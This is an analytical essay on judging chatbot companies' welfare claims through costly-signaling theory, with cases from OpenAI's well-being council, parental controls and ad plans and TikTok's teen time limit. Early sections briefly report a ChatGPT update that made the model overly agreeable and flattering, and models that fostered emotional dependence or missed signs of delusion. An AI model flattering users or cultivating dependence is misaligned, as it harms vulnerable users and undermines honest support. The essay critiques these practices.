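# Costly signals of genuine welfare design in consumer chatbots: how to judge them and how they are faked

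## Why a chatbot company's welfare claims are hard to check

A consumer chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Character.AI, is a program that holds open-ended conversations with the public, for free or for a monthly fee. People use chatbots to draft letters and make sense of lab results, and some use them for company. The companies behind them commonly say that they design for users' well-being, not for time spent. On 4 August 2025, for example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*. The company wrote that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, and cared more about whether people left having done what they came for. It did pay attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, because it believed that returning shows the product is useful.

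Even if all of this is true, it may not help a user judge the company's welfare claims. Companies use *retention* to mean the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. Both usefulness and emotional dependence raise it. Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for emotional needs that harms or displaces other parts of life. A pharmacist who checks a dosage every morning and a widower who cannot sleep without an hour of conversation both count as daily users. OpenAI gave no retention figures in the statement, and a retention figure alone would not have distinguished between these two kinds of use.

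OpenAI was claiming to practise welfare design, which means making product choices intended to leave users better off by their own considered judgement, even when those choices reduce use. Without that last condition, almost any popular product would qualify. OpenAI accepted the condition at least in writing, saying that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. On the same day, it began showing reminders to take a break during long sessions. But outsiders have very little evidence to check such statements against.

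### What a user cannot see

Users see only their own conversations with a chatbot. In older software, what a user could see was often enough to catch a manipulative design, because it was visible on the screen as a box already ticked or a cancel button three menus down. In the opinion piece *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, Luria (2025) argues that chatbots move the manipulation into the replies themselves, in phrases such as "I remember" or a pause that looks like thought. A warm phrase is harder to attribute to deliberate design than a hidden cancel button, because the user cannot tell whether the company chose the phrase, whether it was an accident of training, or whether the user's own messages prompted it.

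Outsiders also cannot see what a chatbot is trained to aim for. In the August statement, OpenAI admitted that an update earlier in 2025 had made its model too agreeable, and said that it had withdrawn the update and changed how it used feedback from users. Users had noticed the flattery, but they could not see which feedback had produced it or why OpenAI had released the update. Outsiders know that OpenAI did not treat the problem as a reason to hold back the launch only because the company chose to publish a review admitting this, which *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) quotes.

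A company can also test a new feature by withholding it from a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else, which is known as a holdout test. For a break reminder, this test gives close to ideal evidence of whether people who get it stop sooner and are glad of it a month later. But users don't know which group they are in and never hear the result.

Users also cannot observe other users. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its GPT-4o model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and called such cases rare without giving a number. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. At that scale, a failure that affects one user in ten thousand affects more than 120,000 people, and nearly everyone else can truthfully say they have never seen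 it.

Long-term effects are the hardest to check because people are bad at noticing slow changes in themselves. Vecchione and colleagues spent six months following 18 adults in the United States who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least weekly. They interviewed all 18, and smaller groups kept four-week diaries, joined focus groups and gave exit interviews. Most participants had started with practical tasks and drifted towards personal matters, often without noticing. One said they noticed the change only when they wondered why a conversation had been so upsetting. Asking users whether they are fine is therefore a weak check. The study cannot establish how common this drift is, because the sample was small and the researchers selected people who already relied on chatbots.

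The same study also found that many participants had lost access to therapy or could not afford it, and that they described real comfort from the chatbot. For someone with no other support, heavy use may be the better of two poor options. Users can't tell whether this is true for them, because they can't know how the same months would have gone without the chatbot. Economists call a product a credence good when buyers cannot assess its quality even after using it. Car repairs are the standard example, and emotional support from a chatbot seems to be another.

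### How the money depends on use

Users who cannot inspect a chatbot's design might at least ask how the company is funded. Chatbot companies draw on subscriptions, advertising, data and the growth that supports their valuation, and these reward frequent use to different degrees.

A flat monthly fee gives a company the weakest reward for long sessions, because each answer adds computing costs while the fee stays the same. In accounting terms, the ideal subscriber pays each month and asks for little. But that subscriber must still renew, and people renew what they habitually use. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of chatbot platforms, also notes that the price of generating answers at a given level of quality has fallen sharply, which weakens the financial reason to limit heavy use. Usage limits can even reverse the incentive, because heavy users may pay more once they reach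 them. After OpenAI corrected a billing error that had followed the launch of its GPT-6.2 models, subscribers were due to hit their limits 40% sooner on one model and 25% sooner on another. Gupta, in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*, observes that this could lead heavy users to buy extra credits or a more expensive plan.

Most users pay nothing. OpenAI said 100 million of its 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one in twelve, were paying subscribers, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting. Advertising is the obvious source of income from the rest. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a test of ads below answers on the free tier and on Go, the $8-a-month plan. More conversations mean more places for ads, so advertising ties income to use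 more closely than a flat fee does.

But ad revenue is tied to particular kinds of use. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by August most ad campaigns on ChatGPT bid for clicks or for outcomes such as a sale. For its first tests, OpenAI had ruled out ads near health, mental health and politics. A long night of confiding in ChatGPT therefore earns no ad money directly, while ten short questions about running shoes might, though the confiding may be what keeps the person around to ask about shoes. Advertising is also still a small share of OpenAI's revenue. Gupta reports that, according to OpenAI's finance chief, advertising had reached an annual rate of $2 billion in November 2026, or $3 billion if extrapolated from a single day of heavy online shopping. OpenAI's total revenue was then running at about $50 billion a year.

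Conversations are also valuable as data for advertising. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites Meta, which uses people's conversations with its AI to personalise advertising. OpenAI says that its ad system may draw on a person's wider use of ChatGPT, depending on country and settings. This gives companies more reason to encourage candour than long use, because one frank conversation about moving house is probably worth more to an advertiser than a month of spelling checks.

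Growth is the least visible of the four. Investors who value a company on its future will pay for users who bring in no revenue yet, and a weekly user count includes each person once, whether they stayed three minutes or thirty hours. A company trying to raise that count has reason to make using the product a habit, but no particular reason to make sessions longer. OpenAI's August 2025 statement fits this pattern well, which is a reason to believe it but also to take little comfort from it.

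These incentives can shift without users noticing any change in the product. In December 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that the company's main measure would now be "time-discounted revenue", meaning expected future income converted to its value today, and that weekly users were only a proxy. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that he wanted projects planned over about six months rather than two years. Counting future income favours keeping users content for years, but a six-month horizon weakens that incentive, because a harm that takes a year to drive people off would fall outside it.

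Eleven months earlier, OpenAI had promised to put user trust and experience ahead of revenue. The two positions do not flatly contradict each other, because Brockman was ranking business measures and also told staff to resist pressures that get in the way of the company's mission. But outsiders cannot see which version OpenAI chooses when a product team finds that the more trustworthy one earns less.

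### Three things "genuine" can mean

People who ask whether a company's concern for users is genuine may be asking about its motives, meaning whether the people in charge value users' welfare for its own sake and would give up some profit for it. They may instead be asking about incentives, meaning whether protecting users is profitable, or about results, meaning whether users are better off.

A company can have incentives to treat its users well without caring about their welfare. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a company that decides, for each query, whether to put an ad in the answer. Its best policy is to show the ad only when the immediate payment exceeds the long-term value of leaving it out, which comes from users who stay and later subscribe. This policy spares users many ads, but the company follows it for money. If advertisers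 pay more, or users turn out to mind ads less, the company will show more ads. Good motives should protect users somewhat longer than these incentives do, although a company with good motives can replace its managers or run short of cash.

A well-meaning company can be wrong about what helps people. A sincere team might build a break reminder that irritates users who are doing fine, while users who are struggling don't read it. A company that cares only about renewals sometimes builds a tool that does people a great deal of good.

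Users need good results, but a company's public actions are mainly evidence of its motives and incentives, and much less of whether its beliefs about users are correct. Motives and incentives are still worth knowing because they will also shape future models, while any measurement of results describes a model that the company may replace next month.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if it costs the same to make, usually nothing, whether or not it is true. Suppose two firms make washing machines. One firm's machines have a 5% chance of breaking down within ten years and the other's have a 40% chance, but a buyer in the shop cannot tell them apart. Both firms can print "built to last" on the box at the same cost, so the slogan is cheap talk.

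Suppose a firm offers free repairs for ten years. If each repair costs $300, the warranty costs the good firm an average of $15 per machine and the bad firm $120. If buyers will pay $50 more for a machine with the warranty, the good firm gains $35 on each sale and the bad firm loses $70. Only the good firm has reason to offer it, so buyers can learn something about the machine from the offer without opening it up. The warranty is a costly signal, an action that is informative because an insincere sender would lose more than they gained by taking it. Expense alone is not enough, because buyers would learn nothing from an expensive advertising campaign that cost both firms the same and brought both the same extra sales.

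Cheap talk can be true, and OpenAI's sentence about time spent may describe its practice exactly. But a company that did track time spent could have published the same sentence with little added risk, since the main risk would be exposure and outsiders rarely see the dashboards. The comparison with a washing machine warranty is imperfect in at least two ways. Buyer and seller can both verify that a machine has broken, while dependence on a chatbot builds slowly and people dispute its causes. A warranty also covers the repair even if the buyer misjudged the firm, whereas someone who misjudges a chatbot company usually gets nothing back.

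### Who has to judge, and what each can observe

A parent who sees only one child and one account can check whether a protection is switched on, and can sometimes notice a change in the child, but cannot learn what the company tested and dropped. A school or employer buying chatbot access for many people is in a slightly better position, because it can ask questions before signing and write the answers into the contract.

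Investors see audited financial figures. When Anthropic, the maker of Claude, filed to sell shares in October 2026, its prospectus gave a net revenue retention of about 900%, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). For every $100 that customers as a group had spent a year earlier, they were now spending about $900. This is good evidence that customers want more of the product, but it doesn't measure how well the people who use it fare.

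Journalists can test the public product, talk to former staff and sometimes obtain documents. Brockman's memo became public because Bloomberg saw a copy. Such reporting can reveal what happens inside the company, but it depends on what someone decides to leak.

Regulators can compel chatbot companies to answer questions about their products. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, opened a study of chatbots that act as companions and sent orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to reply under oath, and its questions are a fair list of the information outsiders lack. The agency asked for any link the company had drawn between income and measures of engagement, and for its plans to make chats longer or more frequent.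 It asked for minutes of use per day at the median and at the 75th and 95th percentiles, because an average can hide the heaviest users. It also asked which safeguards the company had considered and rejected, and why.

Parents will get little of this in a form they can use. Under the order, the FTC reports confidential commercial information only in aggregated or anonymous form, so a published study could describe the industry's practices in detail without revealing which companies follow them.

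## How to test whether a signal tells sincere companies from insincere ones

The standard model of costly signals such as the washing machine warranty comes from the job market, where an employer cannot tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked what an employer could learn from a degree even if studying made nobody better at the job.

### Spence's model

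In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1, counting time and effort as well as fees, and the more productive workers half that. The employer believes that anyone who has reached a certain level of education produces 2 and that everyone else produces 1, and pays them accordingly. Education beyond that level doesn't raise a worker's pay, and neither does education that falls short of it, so every applicant chooses either exactly that level or none.

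If the level is 1.5, a less productive worker who reached it would earn 2 and spend 1.5, keeping 0.5, so he does better to skip education and earn 1. A more productive worker spends only 0.75 and keeps 1.25, which is more than the 1 he would earn without education. The educated workers are then the productive ones, which confirms the employer's belief. Spence shows that this works for any level between 1 and 2. Below 1, the less productive workers would study too, and above 2 nobody would.

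Economists say that a signal separates when only the better kind of sender sends it. Senders pool when both kinds send it and the audience learns nothing. Pooling can last. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and the employer pays the average wage of 1.5 to anyone with a modest education of 0.4 but assumes that anyone without it is less productive and pays them 1. Less productive workers keep 1.1 if they study, so everyone studies and the employer learns nothing from the qualification. Spence also describes the reverse, where the required level is so high that even productive workers would rather accept an average wage. Nobody gets the qualification then, so the employer doesn't hold its absence against anyone.

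In Spence's model of hiring, the employer eventually sees how good each worker is and corrects mistaken beliefs. Chatbot users often cannot do this, so a wrong belief about what a signal means can last for years. But Spence was modelling people who look for work too rarely to build a reputation, whereas chatbot companies are few, well known and sell every month, so they have more to lose from a lie if somebody can detect it.

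### The same arithmetic for a chatbot

This example compares two kinds of chatbot company. A committed company gives some weight to users' welfare apart from its effect on profit, while an engagement-first company protects welfare only when doing so is profitable. Real companies are a mixture of the two. The numbers are illustrative and in arbitrary units of money.

Suppose a committed company and an engagement-first company are each considering whether to stop sending messages that invite absent users back. Parents and schools would trust either company more if it stopped, which would bring in 10. The committed company would lose 6, because it sells yearly subscriptions and few of them depend on these reminders. The engagement-first company would lose 15, because it sells advertising on every visit. Stopping would leave the committed company 4 ahead and the engagement-first company 5 behind,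 so only the committed company stops. A parent who knows these costs can tell the two apart.

Now suppose that a scandal has frightened parents and trust is worth 20. The committed company gains 14 by stopping the messages, but the engagement-first company gains 5 and stops them as well. The companies have pooled. If trust were worth only 4, neither would bother. The signal separates only when its benefit lies between the two costs:

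cost to the committed company < benefit from trust < cost to the engagement-first company

With these costs, the signal works only if trust is worth more than 6 and less than 15. A good signal can therefore stop working even if the protection itself doesn't change. If a newspaper starts ranking chatbots by whether they send these messages, the reward for stopping rises, perhaps enough that every company stops. Users are better off, but readers can no longer learn anything about companies' motives from the ranking. A law requiring the protection removes its value as a signal in much the same way.

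A difference in costs is also not enough by itself. Spence gives the case of education that is available only in amounts of 1 or 3 units. Less productive workers would also find one unit worth getting, and three units would not be worthwhile even for productive workers, so nobody can use education to stand out. Protections often come in fixed amounts too. If the only choices were a small reminder that any company could afford and a strict daily limit that none could, a committed company could not show its commitment.

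### When the protection costs both companies the same

The committed company in this example could stop the messages more easily because it happened to sell subscriptions. Suppose instead that both companies earn their money from advertising, so that stopping the messages costs each of them 15, while trust is again worth 10. Each would then lose 5 in money. But the committed company also cares that its users sleep better and get on with their evenings, and it values that at 8. Its total is 10 + 8 − 15 = +3, so it stops the messages. The engagement-first company would still lose 5, so it keeps sending them.

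This case is consistent with Spence's rule that a signal can't inform if it costs both kinds of sender the same, provided we count the users' gain. Spence treats any enjoyment a student gets from education as a reduction in its cost. If we count the users' gain the same way, the protection has a net cost of 7 for the committed company and 15 for the engagement-first one. Trust is worth 10, so only the committed company benefits from offering the protection.

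Both companies faced the same cost, so its size can't distinguish them. If trust were worth 20, both would pay the 15 and make a profit of 5. A judge who knows only that a company spent a lot on a protection can't tell whether an indifferent company would have spent it too.

The judge also needs to know how much the protection helps users. If the committed company valued the users' gain at 3 instead of 8, the signal would separate the two kinds of company only when trust was worth between 12 and 15, rather than between 7 and 15. An expensive protection that does little for users is therefore poor evidence of care, because caring about users gives a company little extra reason to adopt it.

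Cheap talk is the clearest example of a signal that costs sincere and insincere companies the same. In *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, Wen and Guo (2026) apply Spence's result to companies that exaggerate their use of AI. They argue that text generators let a firm without the technology produce an impressive technical story almost as cheaply as a firm that has it. Their detection system therefore compares Chinese listed companies' claims with their patents, recruitment and research spending, which cost more to fake. Someone judging welfare claims could similarly check whether the company employs anyone to do the work it describes.

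### The dispute over the handicap principle

Biologists have argued since the 1970s over whether cost makes a signal honest. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail is a reliable sign of quality because it is a burden to the bird. He called this the handicap principle and later stated it as a general rule: "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". In 1990 Alan Grafen published mathematical models in which honest displays evolve, and said they vindicated Zahavi. A judge who applied the principle to chatbots would trust a company more the more its protections hurt it.

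Penn and Számadó (2019) argue in *The Handicap Principle* that Grafen misread his own equations. His males display honestly because extra display harms a weak male more than a strong one. The model is therefore nearly identical to Spence's and doesn't require signals to be wasteful. They add that honesty can also rest on a difference in benefits, as it does when only the sincere company values what users gain.

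A signal may even cost an honest sender nothing. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, constructed examples in Grafen's game and another standard game, with the two sides' interests in conflict. Penn and Számadó describe a case from the biologist Magnus Enquist. Two animals want the same food, and each can make one of two cost-free signals, meaning "strong" or "weak". A weak animal that pretends to be strong scares off other weak animals but has to fight the strong ones. If it loses more in those fights than it gains by bluffing, it does better to admit that it is weak, so strong animals can show their strength at no cost.

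Lachmann and colleagues concluded that researchers should measure what a sender would lose by deviating from the honest signal, and focus less on what honest senders spend. *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*, by Cronk, adds that some honest signals between people require little of the sender, and that some of what senders give up has nothing to do with honesty. Számadó co-wrote both papers against the handicap principle, which was still the leading account in biology when he and Penn attacked it. But the case of the two chatbot companies doesn't depend on whether that principle is right about animals. Parents could learn from the committed company's choice because an engagement-first company would have ended up 5 worse off by copying it, not because the committed company's bill was 15.

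A strong signal can cost a sincere company little. Suppose a company signs a contract to refund a year's fees if an auditor finds it sending messages it promised to stop sending. If it has stopped, it pays only for the auditor, but if it secretly continues, it risks a very large bill. Anyone who judges a protection only by how much it cost the company will undervalue this contract.

### Four ways for a signal to cost something

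The refund contract and the cancelled messages impose their costs differently. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) sorts signals into four mechanisms by whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether keeping its word changes that cost. He writes about governments that threaten war. *Decoding Intentions*, by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applies the same four mechanisms to AI. Neither work is about users' welfare, so the chatbot examples here are new.

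A sunk cost is one that the sender has already paid and cannot recover. A chatbot company would incur one by deleting the advertising profiles it had built from users' conversations. The deletion helps tell sincere companies from insincere ones to the extent that the profiles were worth more to a company that meant to exploit them. It does little to restrain the company afterwards, since the company can collect the same data again.

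A company ties its hands when it arranges to be penalized if it breaks a promise. For example, it might promise every subscriber a refund if it ever places ads in conversations about mental health. A company that keeps the promise pays nothing. CSET counts public commitments to test AI models as tied hands. Such a commitment binds a company only if someone can see the breach and is willing to punish it, which is a serious weakness when the promise concerns what a chatbot is trained to aim for.

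Instalment costs are fixed costs that fall due in the future, such as the salaries of clinicians who review conversations for signs of emotional dependence. Quek points out that a sender can often stop paying instalments, so it may also need to tie its hands to be believed. A five-year contract with an outside clinic that includes a penalty for leaving early would be better evidence of sincerity than an in-house team that the company can dismiss at any time.

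The sender incurs reducible costs up front but can offset them by following through. Quek compares the sender to someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. A chatbot company might spend heavily on redesigning its product so that it can charge for finished tasks and give up advertising. The company recovers the investment from new customers if it makes the switch but loses the money if it returns to advertising.

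Quek also tested which kinds of cost people find convincing. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read online that an imaginary Country X was threatening war over a piece of territory. Quek randomly varied the type of cost the threat imposed on Country X and its size, which was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Participants rated how likely Country X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

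| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made the threat no more believable than no cost, except where Country X could recover the cost by following through. One explanation, which Quek takes from earlier work on signalling, is that a sender who chooses a small cost when a larger one is available looks half-hearted. But the experiment measured belief, and people can find a signal convincing even when it isn't informative.

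It also concerned threats, whereas a chatbot company is trying to reassure people, which may be harder. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, compares the two in relations between states. A government that means its threat can stake its reputation on it without expecting to lose anything, because it expects to carry the threat out. A peaceful government that wants to prove its peacefulness usually has to give up weapons or territory that protect it from third parties. Reassuring signals therefore tend to require a sacrifice even from honest senders. Yoder bases this on the kinds of signal scholars have identified, and says that how often each kind occurs is still an empirical question.

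Competition probably puts a committed chatbot company in a similar position. If it stops inviting users back, some will switch to a rival that still does. Committed companies may then limit themselves to modest protections, which engagement-first companies can afford to copy. This makes modest protections weaker evidence of care, but it also means the lack of a dramatic sacrifice shouldn't count too heavily against a company.

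### How far one signal should change a judge's mind

In the simple model, either all committed companies and no engagement-first companies send the signal, or both types behave alike. Real companies will fall somewhere between, because costs vary between companies and managers misjudge them. In computer simulations of a standard signalling game, Kane and Zollman (2015, *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*) found that partly honest signalling was far more likely to evolve than the fully honest but costly kind that the handicap principle predicts. A judge of chatbots should likewise expect a signal to change the probability that a company is sincere without proving it either way.

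The size of the shift depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier a committed company is to show the signal than an engagement-first one. Suppose a judge initially gives a company a 30% chance of being committed, and that 60% of committed companies and 20% of engagement-first companies adopt a certain protection. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3.

Out of 100 such companies, 30 are committed and 18 of those adopt the protection. Of the 70 engagement-first companies, 14 adopt it. So 18 of the 32 adopters are committed, and the judge should now put the chance at 56%. Multiplying the starting odds of 30 to 70 by 3 gives 90 to 70, which is the same result.

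If 55% of engagement-first companies adopt the protection, the judge learns much less from seeing it. About 38 or 39 engagement-first companies now have it alongside the same 18 committed ones, so adoption raises the chance that a company is committed only from 30% to 32%.

People judging a protection tend to ask only whether a caring company would adopt it. They also need to ask how many companies that don't care would have adopted it anyway. Nobody has measured how often either kind of company adopts a given chatbot protection, and this would be hard to measure because it is difficult to tell which companies are committed to welfare and which put engagement first. Both rates have to be estimated from what the protection costs different companies and what it earns them.

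The same method applies when a company lacks the protection. If 60% of sincere companies and 20% of insincere ones adopt it, its absence lowers the chance that the company is sincere from 30% to 18%. If the rates are 60% and 55%, its absence lowers the chance only to 28%. The result also depends on the starting estimate. With rates of 60% and 20%, a judge who started at 10% would reach only 25% after seeing the protection, so two people can agree about a protection and still reasonably disagree about the company.

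### Three objections

A protection may show how a company makes its money without showing whether it cares. Stopping the messages cost the company that sold subscriptions 6 and the one that sold advertising 15, and the whole difference came from how they made their money. An indifferent company that sold subscriptions would have stopped the messages too. Spence remarked that the cost of a signal can track one quality of the sender and be unrelated to another. Yoder finds the same problem between states. China's claims in the South China Sea could serve four different goals, only some of which threaten American interests, and a government with hostile aims has good reason to name a harmless one.

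This objection is correct about many signals, but they are still useful to users because a business model that makes protection cheap does protect people for as long as it lasts. To learn about motives, a judge can compare companies that earn their money in the same way. If two chatbots of similar size are both funded by advertising and only one stops inviting users back, the difference isn't due to their source of income. Even this comparison isn't conclusive, because the two companies may have estimated the cost of the change differently.

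A change in a company's business can also test its sincerity. Yoder argues that a rising state's good behaviour under pressure predicts little about what it will do once the pressure lifts. By the same reasoning, a protection that a company adopted when it sold only subscriptions becomes much better evidence of sincerity if the company keeps it after advertising has made it expensive.

Another complaint is that rich companies can afford more signals than poor ones. A $10 million research fund would be about 0.02% of OpenAI's annualised revenue of $50 billion, but might be more than a small company has in the bank. The large company also has more customers to impress, so the same fund earns it more trust and may well pay for itself whatever the company's motives. A committed start-up may be unable to afford a fund, so not having one is weak evidence of insincerity.

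Differences in company size make signals with a fixed price the hardest to judge. A protection that removes 5% of all use, by contrast, costs each company money roughly in proportion to its income. When companies differ greatly in size, a judge learns more from the share of use or revenue each gives up than from the amount it spends.

The hardest case for the theory is a company whose profits already depend on its users doing well. For example, a tutoring chatbot that charges only when a student passes an exam loses almost nothing by limiting pointless late-night sessions, and may even earn more. An engagement-first company with the same business would set the same limit, so the limit can't show that anyone at the company cares about users. Similarly, in Spence's model, if education raises productivity enough to pay for itself, everyone gets it and it may stop working as a signal.

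It would be unreasonable to mark the tutoring company down for this. Its students have less need to know its motives, but they do need to know whether the arrangement will last. The company can send a useful signal by promising refunds if it ever starts charging by the hour. That promise costs little if it expects to keep the arrangement and a lot if it plans to change it. Yoder reports a related argument from the political scientist James Fearon, who holds that when a strong signal would cost an honest sender nothing, sending only a weak one looks suspicious. If the company refused to make even this promise, students would have some reason to doubt that it expected the arrangement to last.

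### Questions to put to any signal

1. What would a company that cared only about profit lose by doing this, and what would it gain?
2. Is the company free to do otherwise, or does a law, an app store or a large customer already require it?
3. How much better off does the protection leave users?
4. Could the company's size or its source of income explain why it acted and its rivals did not?
5. When does the company pay, and can it stop paying or reverse the change without anyone noticing?
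6. If it broke its word, who would find out, and what would that cost it?
7. Out of ten companies that did not care about users, how many would have done the same?

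## Signals that cost little to fake

Any chatbot company can publish a mission statement and a help page, fund some research, appoint an expert council, add a few optional tools and call the product safe. A company that puts engagement first would lose very little by doing all of this and might gain more trust from parents and regulators, so a judge can infer little about a company's motives from these measures. Some of them do help users, and most would become informative about motives if the company added something that an insincere company would not want to give.

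### Statements, help pages and grants

A company can draft a mission statement in an afternoon. TikTok has publicly called supporting teenagers' safety and well-being one of its "most important commitments", as Allyn, Goodman and Kerr report in *States probed TikTok for years* (2024). TikTok risked little by publishing that sentence, because it would be very hard to prove false. A company that planned to do nothing would be wary of promising that by next June fewer than 5% of its teenage users would be active after midnight, with a named university doing the counting.

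Help pages are nearly as easy to produce, and they mostly reach people who already suspect a problem. They do show that the company knows about the problem, which matters if it later denies knowing. Allyn and colleagues describe TikTok employees proposing educational material on body image and an awareness banner on filters that make faces look thinner or younger. The banner would have left the filters in place. Advice is stronger evidence of genuine welfare design when it appears in the product at a moment when it might make someone stop, and when the company publishes how many people did.

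Research grants cost money, but a large company gets goodwill in return and often some useful research. An engagement-first company would fear an unwelcome finding, so the terms of a grant matter more than its size. Anyone judging a grant should ask who chose the question, whether the researchers can see usage records, and whether the company can stop them from publishing. A company risks more by giving $200,000 with usage records and an unconditional right to publish than by giving $10 million for general work on technology and society.

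Partnerships let a company benefit from an institution's reputation. Keenan, TikTok's head of trust and safety, wrote in *New features for teens and families on TikTok* (2023) that the company had consulted the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital when it chose a daily time limit for teenagers. Keenan did not say what the lab had recommended. If TikTok had published the lab's advice with its decision, readers could have checked whether the company followed it.

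### OpenAI's council on well-being

The lab's research director, David Bickham, also sits on OpenAI's advisory council, which the company announced in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* in October 2025. Through regular check-ins and recurring meetings, members advise OpenAI, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". The announcement mentioned no charter, no power to delay a launch and no right for members to publish a disagreement.

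The council had eight members at its launch, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. OpenAI's page later listed six, with no explanation. *OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included* names Andrew Przybylski, a professor of human behaviour and technology, as an original member, but he is missing from the later list. People leave advisory bodies for many harmless reasons, but anyone judging the council would want to know whether members who leave are free to say why.

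OpenAI says that before the council formally existed, it asked individual members which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager seemed to be in distress, and that their feedback shaped the tone of those messages. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) said that the company was working with the council and a network of physicians on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. This advice may well have improved the product, but all of it concerns how to build things that OpenAI had already chosen to build, and a company that put engagement first would welcome that kind of help too.

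The one serious disagreement on record between the council and OpenAI became public through the Wall Street Journal rather than through OpenAI. Hours after the company introduced the council, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. When OpenAI briefed the members on the plan in January 2026, they unanimously objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises the Journal's report. They argued that AI erotica could encourage unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways round the age checks. OpenAI had already told them it intended to go ahead.

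In March 2026 OpenAI postponed the feature and then shelved it indefinitely. The council may have contributed, but The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that employees and investors had also objected. The company's age-detection system had also at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. OpenAI now wants to wait for long-term research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. Outsiders can't tell what the company would have done if the council alone had objected.

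The council would be a much better signal if it could delay launches. Suppose a company loses 3 units, on the arbitrary scale of the earlier examples, each time a launch is delayed. Suppose also that the council would delay one in ten of a committed company's launches and six in ten of an engagement-first company's. Over ten launches, the committed company would lose 3 units and the engagement-first company 18. If giving the council this power would earn either company trust worth 10 units, only the committed company would be better off doing so.

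An advisory council works only if its members are willing to object. A published charter would help, because it could set out who appoints and dismisses members, which launches they must review and how early they see them. Publishing dissent would also help, since outsiders could count how often the company overrules its advisers. A company might fairly worry that it can't discuss early drafts freely with people who may publicise a disagreement. That worry is much weaker after launch, when the council could publish its objections alongside the company's reasons for overruling them.

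### Optional tools

An optional tool can be strict and still cost the company almost nothing if few people switch it on. If 2% of users adopt a tool that cuts their use by 30%, total use falls by 0.6%.

OpenAI's parental controls work only if a parent and a teenager both agree to link their accounts, and either can end the link, as a researcher at RAND, a policy institute, explains in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is safer for teens* (2026). The researcher and colleagues found in a 2025 survey that nearly one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and that nearly two-thirds of those had told nobody. Parents who don't know about these conversations have little reason to look for the controls.

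OpenAI's parental controls can still be very useful to a parent who finds them. But in its February update the company reported only "encouraging engagement from families", which could describe 2% of families or 40%. Anyone judging this signal would learn far more from the share of teenagers' accounts that have the controls switched on, and the share that still have them on three months later.

### TikTok's 60-minute limit

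TikTok's time limit for teenagers shows how little a prominent protection can cost a company. On 1 March 2023, TikTok announced that every account belonging to someone under 18 would automatically get a 60-minute daily limit. Teenagers who reached the limit could enter a passcode and keep watching, which Keenan described as making "an active decision". Those who turned the limit off and then watched for more than 100 minutes in a day would be prompted to set their own.

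Chapman (2023), in *TikTok is installing a 1-hour time limit for children and teens*, noted on the day of the announcement that many teenagers could simply keep watching. As evidence, Keenan wrote that an earlier prompt had increased the use of TikTok's screen-time tools by 234% in tests. But a rise from 3 users in 100 to 10 would produce about that figure, and it measures how many people used a tool, not how long they watched.

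TikTok's own measurements became public by accident. Several US states sued the company in October 2024, after an investigation of more than two years by 14 attorneys general. Kentucky's lawyers had blacked out the internal material in their complaint, but Kentucky Public Radio recovered about 30 pages by copying and pasting the hidden text. A state judge then sealed the whole complaint.

According to the complaint, TikTok found in an experiment that teenagers' average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107 with the time-limit prompts. Louisville Public Media (2024) and Allyn and colleagues give the same figures. The drop is about 1.4%. If nobody had been able to watch for more than 60 minutes a day, the average would have fallen by at least 48.5 minutes.

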